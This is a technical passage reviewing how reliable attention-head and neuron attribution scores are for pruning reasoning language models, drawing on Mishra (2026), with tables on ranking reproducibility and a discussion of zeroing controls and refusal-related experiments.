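Pruning methods for reasoning models depend on similar scores. *Pruning via Causal Attribution Preserves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, for example, masks attention heads on a set of reasoning problems and uses the loss in performance to decide which weights to keep. In *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, Mishra (2026) examined how reliable such scores are in four reasoning models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The study scored attention heads by replacing their output with its average, and neurons by attribution patching, but did not test LRP.

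The first problem was the choice of tokens. How much removing a head lowers the probability of the correct final answer is a poor measure of its importance, because the model has usually already stated the answer in its reasoning and only has to copy it. The four models gave the answer tokens probabilities above 99.6%, and removing most heads changed these very little. In each of the two models trained on the outputs of a larger reasoning model, a single head received at least 97% of the measured importance, and the order of the rest was close to arbitrary.

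Mishra removed 40 of the 336 heads in one 1.5-billion-parameter model and 44 of 336 in the other. Accuracy on GSM8K was 27.6 and 32.2 points lower, respectively, when the ranking came from the answer tokens than when it came from the reasoning tokens. Results for the 7-billion-parameter models varied too much to show whether the choice of tokens mattered.

AttnLRP usually starts from the raw score, so its relevances would not vanish in the same way. Relevance for the answer token might still mostly reflect the copying. To learn how the model reached its answer, a user would have to compute relevance for tokens in the reasoning.

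The second problem was size. One of the models has 250,880 MLP neurons. The median effect of removing a single neuron was 0.000024 on the model's loss (the logarithm of perplexity), while tiny disturbances comparable to rounding errors already changed the loss by about 0.0001. Mishra then split the texts into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the neurons, or groups of neurons, in the same order:

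| Neurons removed together | Rank correlation between the halves |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 3 | −0.37 |
| 30 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.78 |

Rankings became reproducible only for groups of about 100 neurons, which the paper attributes to cancellation. Removing a whole group of 100 neurons raised the loss in 45 of 50 groups, but the sum of the neurons' individual effects was negative in all 50.

The evidence for cancellation is weaker than the evidence that single effects are unmeasurable. If most individual effects are smaller than the rounding error, a sum of 100 of them is unreliable too. Random errors would make about half of the sums negative, so 50 negative sums out of 50 suggest a systematic bias in the measurement. Mishra also reports that attribution patching failed a check against actually removing single neurons, with a rank correlation of 0.65.

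A single neuron could still matter despite these results. Case studies select extreme neurons, which a median does not describe. The study also averaged over whole passages of reasoning, and a neuron that affects one word in a thousand would barely change such an average. The cold neuron in Phi-1.5 may well have mattered for "Arctic" and little else. Even in the reasoning model, removing the top 1% of neurons raised the loss by 0.70, compared with at most 0.085 for random groups, so the ranking was informative about sets of neurons but unreliable for individual ones.

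Someone who claims that one neuron matters to a prediction should show that its effect exceeds the measurement error and that the ranking holds up on similar texts. For claims about general abilities, it is safer to test sets of neurons. Attention heads are large enough to measure one at a time, and the choice of attribution method may matter less for them. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) scores heads and MLPs by how well small circuits preserve performance. On an addition task, AttnLRP got 1.19 and integrated gradients got 1.20, although gradient × input got only 0.14.

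Mishra also tried to isolate neurons for reasoning by subtracting each neuron's importance for other text from its importance for reasoning. Removing these neurons damaged reasoning less than removing the most important neurons overall (0.42 against 0.70 for 1% of neurons). A similar subtraction had worked for refusal. One likely reason for the difference is that refusing is a narrow decision about how to begin an answer, while written reasoning uses most of a language model's abilities.

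### Zeroing and abnormal states

Zeroing neurons can put a model in an unusual state, just as zeroing input embeddings can. Suppose a neuron's activation is about 5 on every text. The activation carries no information about the input, but the later layers were trained with it near 5, so setting it to zero could disrupt them badly. Replacing the activation with its average, as Mishra did for heads, would change almost nothing.

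Eswar and colleagues argue that their design removes this problem. As in the deletion tests for inputs, they subtract the perplexity after zeroing the lowest-ranked rows from the perplexity after zeroing the highest-ranked rows, which is meant to cancel any general disruption from zeroing. But for AttnLRP on LLaMA-3.1-8B, the subtraction is 8.32 million minus 830, which barely changes the first number. Random removal should give a gap near zero, but it gave −116,854 on that model and −5.1 million on Qwen3-8B.

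The evidence from refusals is better. The random controls zeroed equally many rows in the same layers, so they should have disrupted the models by a similar amount, yet the models rarely refused under these controls. For hate and crime, the edited model still wrote fluent text, with a perplexity of 13. In the medical and legal cases, the model had lost most of its other abilities, so it is less clear what its refusals mean.

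Controls need enough random draws to be informative. In a preliminary test, Mishra removed the head ranked most important from a 7-billion-parameter model, and the model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 68.8% to 1.4%. Removing two of three randomly chosen heads made almost no difference, but removing the third lowered accuracy by 45 points. A smaller control could have made the top-ranked head look either unique or far less special, depending on which heads were drawn.

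Retraining the model after each removal would let it adapt to the missing parts, but it might learn to do the task with other neurons. The test would then measure which neurons a model can learn to do without, rather than which neurons the original model used.
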